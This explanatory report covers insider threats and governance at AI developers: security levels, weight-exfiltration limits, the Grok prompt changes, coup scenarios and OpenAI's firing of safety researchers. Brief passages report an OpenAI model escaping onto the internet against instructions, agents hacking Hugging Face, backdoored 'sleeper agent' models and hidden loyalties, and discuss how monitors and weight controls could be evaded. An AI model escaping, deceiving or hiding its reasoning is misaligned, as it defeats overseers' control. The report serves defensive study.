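RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and described five levels of security. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and should stop a stronger kind of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Least privilege; a log of access to sensitive files |
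| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; a log of every sensitive action |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Fewer people with access; approval by more than one person; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; sweeps for hidden devices |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; no personal devices near the weights; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
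| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; no alternative way in if someone loses a key |

A company at level 2 has no particular defence against its own employees, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks remaining there.

A developer that adopts Level 5 accepts the risk of being locked out of its own model. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault, and nobody can retrieve a lost key. The cryptographers' association had to hold another election because of a lost key. An AI developer could lose a model that cost $78 million to train, unless it kept another copy under a different key. The developer could train the model again, so the risk is still reasonable if a leak, which can't be undone, would be far worse than losing the model.

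The experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said no developer could keep the weights secure without reducing the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. If each person posed the one-in-10,000 yearly risk assumed earlier for NSA administrators, the chance of a theft each year would be almost 10 percent with 1,000 people and 0.3 percent with 30.

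Much of this disagreement goes away if staff can use a model without being able to copy its weights. RAND points out that most work with a model doesn't require reading the whole weights file. A researcher can send the model questions or run a standard experiment through software that returns only the results. If 970 of the 1,000 people worked that way, the company would get most of the benefit of the smaller group without excluding anyone from research, as long as the software had no serious flaws.

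### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that has consulted security staff from the leading developers, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

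The draft puts the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Only tested and cryptographically signed programs may run there, so researchers can't try out new code there. Two people must authorise each critical operation, and for operations on the weights, one of them must hold the highest of five company clearances. Two authorised people must also be present in the protected zones at all times. Anyone without the top clearance needs a continuous escort.

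The escort rule could become expensive, because the protected zones include every place from which staff can reach the isolated network. If 500 researchers work there, the company must either escort them all day or give many of them the top clearance. Escorting them in groups of five would take 100 escorts. Clearing them all would be cheaper, but the group with top clearance would then no longer be small and carefully watched.

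Thiergart and colleagues want two-person authorisation partly because private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as governments can. They leave open whether vetting by companies could be enough. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme that would include personnel security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that US agencies tell developers more about how foreign states approach their employees. This information would probably help, but even government vetting doesn't prevent every leak, since Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both held clearances when they leaked classified documents.

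The draft also shows how security can limit research. Large amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this problem as an open question and speculate that updates could instead be carried between sites once a day.

### How Anthropic's two-party control works

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced stronger protections in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what happens when an employee needs access to the weights:

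1. The employee proves their identity with a physical security key, a small device that a remote attacker can't copy by stealing a password.
2. They give a reason for the request.
3. A second person authorises it at the time of the request, so nobody can collect approvals in advance.
4. The access lasts for a limited period and then ends automatically.

Ending access automatically is probably more useful than it looks. Suppose an engineer needs the weights 20 times a year for four hours each time. With permanent access, the engineer's account could reach the weights during all 8,760 hours of the year. With temporary access, it could reach them for only 80 hours, or about 1 percent of the year. An outsider who took over the account at a random moment would almost always have to persuade one of the engineer's colleagues to grant access. The security team would also have far fewer hours of access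 to monitor.

The control is weaker against a malicious engineer, who can wait until the job requires the weights, then give an honest approver a true reason and get access. Google's proxy shows the approver the exact command, whereas Anthropic describes approving access for a period, during which the engineer might do something else. Anthropic gives no figures on how often approvers refuse. Second nurses in the hospital simulation could look for visible errors, but a true reason contains no error for an approver to catch.

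Other controls have to cover that gap. Anthropic's public log of policy changes (2026) lists plans from October 2024 for research tools that give no direct access to the weights, and for decoys such as fake weight files. Hardly anyone has a good reason to open a decoy, so an alert from one is much less likely to be false than an alert about a large download. But a careful insider who knows which file is real would avoid the decoy.

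These controls limit what staff can copy. The power to change a running model's instructions or code is separate and needs its own approvals.

### Making the file slow to steal

The size of a large model, usually a nuisance, also makes it harder to steal. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its weights. The limits should give its security team time to notice an unusual transfer and block it. The calculation is simple:

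**time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ rate in bits per second**

RAND estimated that the largest models took up terabytes of storage. A file of 2 terabytes contains 16 trillion bits, so copying it takes this long:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days |
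| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could finish copying the weights in less than an hour. At 10 megabits, the security team would have more than two weeks to catch him, and it wouldn't need to guess his intentions as an approver would. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025 and published no rates, so readers can't tell which row of the table applied. It expected the limits eventually to become low enough that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult.

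RAND's experts also disagreed about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to normal work. Both could be right about different computers. A research cluster rarely needs to send much data outside, so a low limit there would disrupt little work. A public service sends answers to users all day. If a million people each receive 50 words a second, at six bytes a word, the service sends out 2.4 gigabits a second. A thief who added only 1 percent to that traffic would have the whole file in about eight days. The company would therefore need to check what data was leaving as well as how much.

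Thieves can also compress the model before copying it. Engineers often shrink models to a quarter of their original size with some loss of quality, which would cut the eight days to two. A slow network doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so developers have to control physical access to the machines as well as limiting the network.

### Which insiders count

The protections belong to Anthropic's third AI safety level, ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required this level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security part was meant to stop thieves who don't work for a state. It divided Anthropic's own insiders into two groups:

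- A "basic" insider has no access to systems that process model weights, not even for a limited time.
- A "sophisticated" insider has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

The names "basic" and "sophisticated" are misleading because they describe access, not skill. An engineer who is allowed to request the weights for an afternoon would count as sophisticated even if careless, and an expert hacker in the finance department would count as basic.

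On 14 May 2025, shortly before activating ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote in the policy. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard had to stop. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it meant the standard no longer had to stop the people best placed to steal the weights.

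Anthropic uses two-party control to restrict employees who can request access, and it promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. It declined to claim that those defences were already good enough. Admitting this is better than promising protection that doesn't exist, but Anthropic made the change just before the standard took effect, so it looks as though the company weakened the standard in order to meet it.

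The reasons for the exclusion are also incomplete. Anthropic left out states that specifically target it, and a few private groups with similar resources, because it expected the model to add little to the harm they could already do. That reasoning works for a government with its own weapons scientists, but not for an engineer who publishes stolen weights, because anyone could then use them, including the people with basic training whom ASL-3 was supposed to hold back.

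Critics also argued that staff at the cloud companies whose data centres run Anthropic's models were not "insiders" in any ordinary sense. In its policy, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, so in the critics' view it also promised protection against a cloud company's executives and technicians. They doubted that Anthropic could protect against people with physical access to the machines. If Anthropic did count these people as sophisticated insiders, the critics said, the policy's exclusion of such insiders might cover thousands of people, where readers had assumed fewer than a hundred.

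An Anthropic employee replied that he had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had such access. He believed the company was well protected against partners' staff who could reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights. He conceded that he didn't know why the definition referred to "systems that process model weights", and said he would argue for clearer wording. Others pointed out that cloud companies design their systems to keep their own operators away from customers' data. The critics answered that people with physical access have defeated such designs many times. The critics made the stronger case about the wording, but the argument about security depends on technical details that outsiders can't check.

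Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The new version, 3.0, requires the company to publish reports on the risks of all its deployed models and safety roadmaps with detailed goals. The company made three smaller revisions by the end of May. The log's 2026 entries don't mention insiders, so it is unclear from the log whether the rewrite kept the exclusion. Since a change in April, a trust that helps govern the company can request outside review of the risk reports. Such a review would be one way to find out how well the company restricts its own staff.

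The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to set a security goal that covers insider threats. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended security levels from RAND's scale for particular dangerous capabilities, so it covers insiders only when the recommended level is 3 or higher. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tied stronger security controls to its ratings of a model's dangerous capabilities. The European code has the broadest wording of the three, but a company can include insiders in its goal without having controls that would stop them.

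### Two criminal cases, neither about weights

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. The material concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors also alleged that while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building, which made it look as if Ding was at work.

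Limits on outgoing data would hardly have affected him. At 100 kilobytes per page, 5,000 pages would be 500 megabytes, which even a 10-megabit-per-second connection could send in less than seven minutes. RAND anticipated this problem and focused on weights partly because a model's design is so much smaller that an engineer can memorize it.

The second case is still an allegation. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, and allege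 that he asked AI chatbots for help building it.

The room had no security camera when someone installed the recorder. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September. A bag found in another room contained his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. A November Reuters article, republished by NDTV, cited a court filing that says he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture.

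Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and denied any foreign involvement. He pointed out that prosecutors had charged Alfozan only under a law on recordings, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, as Mint reported in an article from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

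If the allegations are true, requiring a second person to approve access to the weights would not have helped, because the recorder was meant to pick up what executives said. The relevant control is sweeping rooms for devices, which RAND recommends from level 3. OpenAI said the recorder had been there for only a few days, so its security team seems to have done fairly well.

Neither case shows how common such insiders are. One security consultant told the Wall Street Journal that catching one person means "half a dozen" more are out there, but he gave no evidence and his firm sells threat assessments. The two cases do suggest that an insider may not go after the weights first. Documents and conversations are easier to take, and a rival company may find them more useful than weights it can't openly use.

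### Who could read OpenAI's code

Reuters also reported, citing five people familiar with the company, that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Some employees had complained to executives and the board for years, and came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

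OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. The shared repository doesn't contain the critical details of its models, their weights or all of the company's code. The company said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. According to one of Reuters' sources, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

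The two accounts differ mainly over how much a thief could learn from the code repository, which OpenAI's critics don't claim contained the weights. OpenAI doesn't deny that many employees could read code they didn't need. The sources are anonymous and some may hold grudges, while the company has a strong incentive to reassure investors before it goes public.

Some independent evidence supports the critics. In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, using a rival's AI model, and reached internal systems that included the shared repository. An outsider who takes over an ordinary employee's account can read whatever that employee can. The repository's size and complexity used to give some protection, because a thief could spend weeks looking for anything valuable, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

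Other companies besides OpenAI have this problem. In October another security company said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some customers' business contact details and basic account records, which neither confirms nor rules out the claim about the Slack channels.

Sharing code also helps engineers find mistakes and avoid doing the same work twice, and researchers used to the openness of universities may not want to work without it. Dividing the code could also hide warning signs, as divided records did before the Fort Hood shooting. The best compromise is probably to let staff read ordinary code freely but close off the few parts that would most help a competitor or an attacker.

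### Does security slow research?

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. No developer seems to have published a measurement of how much such controls slow its work. Anthropic said its stricter reviews of code changes had not significantly slowed its engineers, but it gave no figures. RAND's experts gave widely differing estimates, and the measures that seemed likely to cost the most were also the most controversial.

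Protecting weights is much cheaper than restricting access to a shared repository that nearly everyone uses, because it affects fewer people. As a rough calculation, suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, and a new restriction takes ten minutes out of everyone's eight-hour day. That is 2 percent of their time, or about $21 million a year. If the restriction affects only the 50 people who need to handle weights directly, it costs about $1 million a year.

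Whether either is worth the money depends on L. If the company counts only the $78 million it would cost to train such a model again, the $21 million restriction has to lower the yearly chance of theft by 27 percentage points, which is hardly plausible. If a theft would do $10 billion of damage, a reduction of about 0.2 points is enough. Much of that damage might fall on the public, through weapons or cyberattacks, rather than on the company. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on security, even if it calculates correctly.

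The argument from competition is weaker than DePue's remark suggests. Losing 2 percent of its research time for a year sets a company back about a week. If a competitor steals its latest weights, the company loses its whole lead over that competitor in one day. A week may still feel like a lot to managers in a close race, particularly because they notice every delay and may never learn of a theft.

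Developers could settle much of this with records they already have. A two-party control system can easily log when an employee requests access and when a colleague approves it, so a company could publish the typical wait and the share of requests that approvers refuse. It could also introduce a new restriction in some teams a few months before others and compare how many experiments the two groups finish.

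## The Grok prompt changes: who may alter an AI system

An insider who alters a model, rather than stealing a copy, can affect everyone who uses it, sometimes by adding a single sentence. In February and May 2025, somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without proper approval. xAI attributed both changes to individual employees and promised after the second that staff would no longer be able to make such changes without review. Such review can restrain ordinary employees but is much less likely to restrain the people who run the company.

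### The instruction about Musk and Trump

A system prompt is text that a developer puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Changing a model's weights requires more training, but anyone who can edit the system prompt can change the model's answers almost immediately by writing instructions in plain English.

Soon after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a user of X, Elon Musk's social network, asked the model who spread the most disinformation there and told it to print its instructions. eWeek reported that one instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

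Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, said that an employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation and that Musk was not involved. Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change. Both statements can be true if the change went through review without anyone reading it properly.

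xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out, and Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should because the prompts were open. That is partly fair, since outsiders did catch the problem. But they caught it only because someone happened to ask the right question, after the instruction was already in use.

### The change of 14 May

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports that users who asked about unrelated subjects, such as why business software is hard to replace, got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed the claim that white farmers there face genocide. By the next day Grok seemed to be behaving normally.

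xAI said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that someone had "circumvented" the existing review of prompt changes. It did not say who or how. Grok produced its own account of the instruction when users asked, but chatbots often invent such details. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, which naturally led to speculation about him, but this is not evidence that he ordered the change.

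The two incidents need different remedies. More careful reviewers might have stopped the February change, but the May change never reached them. Preventing another change like the one in May would require software that blocks any prompt a second person hasn't approved, much as Google's machines run only reviewed programs. The administrators of that software would also need a second person's approval, or one of them could switch the check off.

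The May change was also very crude. If an instruction had affected only one answer in 1,000, on one subject and in one country, users might not have noticed it for months.

### What happened to xAI's promises

xAI made three promises after the May incident. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock.

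The first serious test came in July, when Grok began posting antisemitic tropes on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". Around the same time, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. In an explanation reposted on the web page *Groks instructies*, xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model. It said that old code had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by other users for 16 hours.

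The software developer Simon Willison compared xAI's explanation with its published prompts and found that the line xAI blamed, about being "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", had never appeared in them (Willison, 2025). xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically.

So xAI had broken its promise to publish in the case where publication mattered most. The monitoring team also looks weak. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once, but the faulty update was active for 16 hours in all. There is no sign that anyone bypassed review in July. xAI called the change an update and didn't blame a rogue employee. That isn't reassuring, because it suggests that the company's normal process let the change through.

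Publication then seems to have lapsed. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed xAI and Anthropic as the only two of eight developers that published system prompts for their leading models. But as of late September 2026, the public prompt collection of SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself, had not changed since 18 November 2025, though the company had updated other software hosted alongside it that month. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reported the launch of a newer model, Grok 4.6, in a programming tool in August. It is far more likely that the company stopped publishing its prompts than that it left them unchanged for ten months while releasing new models. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, had warned of this risk from the start, writing in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that publication might be "transparency theater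 that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon".

### Changes that the owner wanted

The New York Times used xAI's old prompts to recreate earlier versions of Grok and asked them 41 political questions. By 11 July 2025, updates had shifted the answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reported that some of the changes followed Musk's complaints.

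A newspaper's owner may choose its politics, and a chatbot's owner can reasonably claim the same right. But readers usually know a newspaper's leanings, whereas xAI advertised Grok as politically neutral. Requiring a second employee to approve each prompt change would have made little difference, because few employees would refuse a change that the owner had asked for in public.

Grok 4, released that July, also favoured Musk's views, apparently without being told to. When the news agency AFP asked it whether people should colonise Mars, it looked up Musk's recent posts and gave his opinion as its main answer, according to SpaceDaily. xAI explained that when users asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that it had no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. Reviewers who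 look only at proposed changes to the prompt would probably miss a tendency like this, because it came from the model's training.

### Why stopping should take only one person

Requiring two people to approve any change to a prompt delays harmful changes. If the rule also covers removing a prompt, it delays fixing the problem too, especially when the problem starts at 3:15 in the morning.

Suppose that one alarm in four is real and that finding a second person takes an hour. Waiting then adds an hour of harm in a quarter of cases. If one person can stop the chatbot alone, users lose it needlessly in the other three-quarters, say for an hour until a colleague turns it back on. Letting one person act is better if an hour of the harmful behaviour is more than three times as bad as an hour without the chatbot. If only one alarm in 100 is real, it has to be more than 99 times as bad.

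Restoring the last approved prompt is less disruptive than shutting the chatbot down, because users keep a working service. It is also fairly safe, since two people have already approved that version. However, the engineer should be able to restore only the most recent approved version. Otherwise, a malicious engineer could choose an older one that lacks a later security fix.

One person's power to stop a system can also be abused. In November 2017 a worker on his last day at Twitter deactivated Donald Trump's account, which stayed offline for 11 minutes. The outage did little damage, but someone could use the same power to sabotage a rival team, help a competitor or extort money from the company. The best protection is probably to alert several colleagues immediately and let any two of them overrule the halt. Other Minuteman crews can similarly overrule a crew that blocks a launch.

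This reasoning assumes that the system has a safe state. A chatbot that stops answering mostly causes annoyance, but a sudden halt could be dangerous if a hospital or power company relies on the model, or if the developer uses it to watch other models for signs of attack. In those cases, the developer needs a tested substitute before it lets one person shut the model down.

### What developers have published about halting a model

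Developers have written more about who approves a release than about who can stop a model already in use. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision on safeguards to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership made the decisions, subject to the board.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies, recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group. It described as unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It found no procedure at xAI that connected dangerous test results to deployment decisions.

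A total ban on overriding the advisory group would be too broad, because an executive who holds back a model the group has approved sacrifices some revenue but protects the public. The danger comes when an executive wants to release a model the group wants to stop. OpenAI could ban only that kind of override, so that a release would need approval from both the group and the executive.

Companies sometimes halt their own models. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and brought it back after improving its safeguards, although no law required this. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* calculated that the company took at least ten weeks to tell the public. A government can also order a halt.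 The US Commerce Department had Anthropic suspend its Claude Fable 5 model within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. This power protects the public if a company's leaders won't act, but officials could also misuse it, for instance against a company that had criticised them.

### When the insider runs the company

The controls described so far assume that the company's leaders want them to work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what happens if the leaders are the threat. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. They are concerned about executives of AI companies as well as heads of state and military officials.

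Their argument starts from the fact that a would-be dictator has always needed other people. Soldiers have to follow his orders, officials have to run his government, and enough of them can stop him by refusing. AI systems that could do this work would remove that check. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which it could happen:

- Leaders replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them and obey orders that people would refuse.
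- Somebody trains hidden loyalties into a model, so that it appears to serve everyone while secretly advancing one person's interests.
- A few people get sole use of AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A milder form of exclusive access already exists. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before announcing it. Staff may also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety filters. Six weeks with a somewhat better model would not enable a coup, but exclusive access could matter much more if each model helped to build the next and the company's lead grew.

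### How a hidden loyalty might work

Hidden loyalties are the hardest of the three dangers to detect. An insider might proceed like this:

1. He adds training examples that make the model favour him, but only in certain circumstances.
2. The company tests the model and finds nothing, because the tests don't reproduce those circumstances.
3. Engineers use the model to write code and prepare training data for its successor, and it passes the loyalty on.
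4. Government departments and armed forces adopt the successor.
5. The circumstances arise, and all the copies act for him at once.

The second step has experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which shows that a concealed rule can survive ordinary precautions. However, following a simple rule about dates is much simpler than secretly pursuing somebody's interests in situations that person did not foresee.

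The third step is more speculative, though developers' working practices increasingly allow for it. Transformer reports that Claude writes over 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code. Delaney and colleagues warn that a rogue person or model could corrupt the training of later models, and that the effects could compound and be hard to detect.

### Fewer thieves and fewer witnesses

Developers limit access to their models to prevent theft, but this also reduces the number of people who could notice that somebody had tampered with one. Take the earlier assumption that each person with access has a one-in-10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. Suppose also that, if the leaders tampered with the model, each person would have a 1% chance of noticing and reporting it:

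| People with access | Chance of a theft in a year | Chance that somebody reports tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 300 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10% | over 99.9% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 30 nearly eliminates the risk of theft, but it would give the leaders about a three-in-four chance of getting away with misuse. The actual chance could be higher, because the leaders would choose the 30 people and could pick their friends.

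The table's figures are invented. It also overstates the conflict, because a witness doesn't need to be able to copy anything. A developer could let several hundred employees read the prompts, the training data and the record of changes, while only 30 could handle the weights. Some of that material is secret too, but losing it would usually do less harm than losing the weights.

Finding a hidden loyalty may require deeper access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, failed. Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, but outsiders who can only talk to a model probably can't detect hidden loyalties reliably. They could inspect the model properly on the developer's secure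 machines without taking a copy.

### Remedies, and how far they reach

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models to refuse to help anyone with a coup, including the company's own leaders. They also recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, securing them better against tampering, being open about what they can do and how companies use them, and giving several institutions access to the best capabilities.

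Sharing advanced capabilities more widely is the most debatable of these. It would prevent one group from having them alone, but it would also give more people the means to do harm, and each new institution would have its own careless and malicious insiders. A sensible compromise would be to share defensive tools, such as software that finds security flaws, with courts, legislatures and rival companies, while keeping weapons knowledge restricted.

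If models are trained to refuse to help with a coup, someone has to define what counts as one. A lawful government may need to act fast and in unusual ways in a real emergency, and a model that mistook this for a seizure of power would refuse to help the legitimate authorities. An executive who controls training could also remove the rule, though this would be harder if it required approval from people the executive couldn't dismiss.

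There are good reasons to think a coup is unlikely in the near future. The scenario depends on AI far more capable than today's, and on armed forces trusting it with weapons. Competition may also prevent any one company from keeping a large lead, and a government that bought its systems from several developers would be harder to capture through one of them. But these are weaker reasons to delay the audits, which cost little compared with training a model and would be much less useful once the models doing the auditing might share the hidden loyalty.

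Later work on internal use covers both AI systems that misbehave on their own and employees who abuse their access. To guard against such employees, Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report to regulators how many people have each kind of access, how the company monitors them and which operations need several people's approval. They want this part of the report kept confidential because a malicious insider could use it as a guide. They note that Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that its third safety level still didn't cover sophisticated insiders.

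Under their scheme, a new system prompt does not by itself require a new report, though the company may mention it in the next quarterly one. That makes sense for the hundreds of trivial edits a company makes. But the Grok incidents show that one line can drastically change a model's behaviour, and a line telling an internal model to hide certain results from the safety team would also count as a prompt update. The company could instead report any change, however short, that affects whom the model obeys or what it conceals.

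The bigger weakness is that the company writes these reports itself, so leaders who are abusing its models can leave out the abuse. California requires the largest developers to report about every three months on risks from internal use. They can file privately, the law sets no minimum content, and a single science adviser reviews what they send, according to Transformer. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but these will only check whether a company follows its own safety plan. Auditors would not have to look for a hidden loyalty unless the company's leaders had included that search in the plan.

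## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers: secrecy and outside scrutiny

Controls against leaks also affect who can warn the public about a dangerous model. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, over unapproved contact with outsiders, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. They deny sharing any secrets and believe the company had other reasons for firing them. Two weeks later Anthropic approved extensive contact with outsiders in advance, giving six external evaluators almost the same access as its own risk staff.

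### Reasoning that people can read

Since late 2024, many AI models have written out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Reading these steps gives people a chance to notice a model planning something it shouldn't. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve that chance. Wang co-authored the paper, as did leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

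A developer could design a model to do more of its reasoning internally, as numbers that nobody can easily read. This might let the model solve harder problems, but its monitors would see less of its reasoning. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, staff at several companies discussed such designs in the summer of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

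By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a copy without the company's secrets.

By then Greenblatt was working with OpenAI on a separate matter, the investigation of a hack. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) investigate. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, wrote to him on the company's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

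### From a news story to the dismissals

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused" and also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. A week later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote in a letter that OpenAI had acknowledged Astra would be harder to monitor, and asked why the company had deployed it.

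OpenAI started looking for The Information's source. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. Its security team had found the recorder hidden in an executive meeting room the day before, after the search had begun.

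OpenAI's first statement did not name anyone. In *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, Constantin (2026) cited a Bloomberg source who said some of the shared information concerned how OpenAI's systems are built. On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the company's safety committees, and OpenAI answered the next day.

### What is agreed and what is disputed

Both sides agree that some of the researchers used Signal to contact an outsider, that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, and that Wang could open an executive's email. They also agree on the letter's recommendations, which were to embed outside auditors, keep models monitorable and let safety researchers talk openly with outsiders.

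OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether anyone passed on confidential information and why the company fired them. OpenAI says its investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also claims all three broke the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In the statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI also mentions a "significant breach of trust" that is not in the letter. It says it forgives good-faith mistakes, has never fired anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private.

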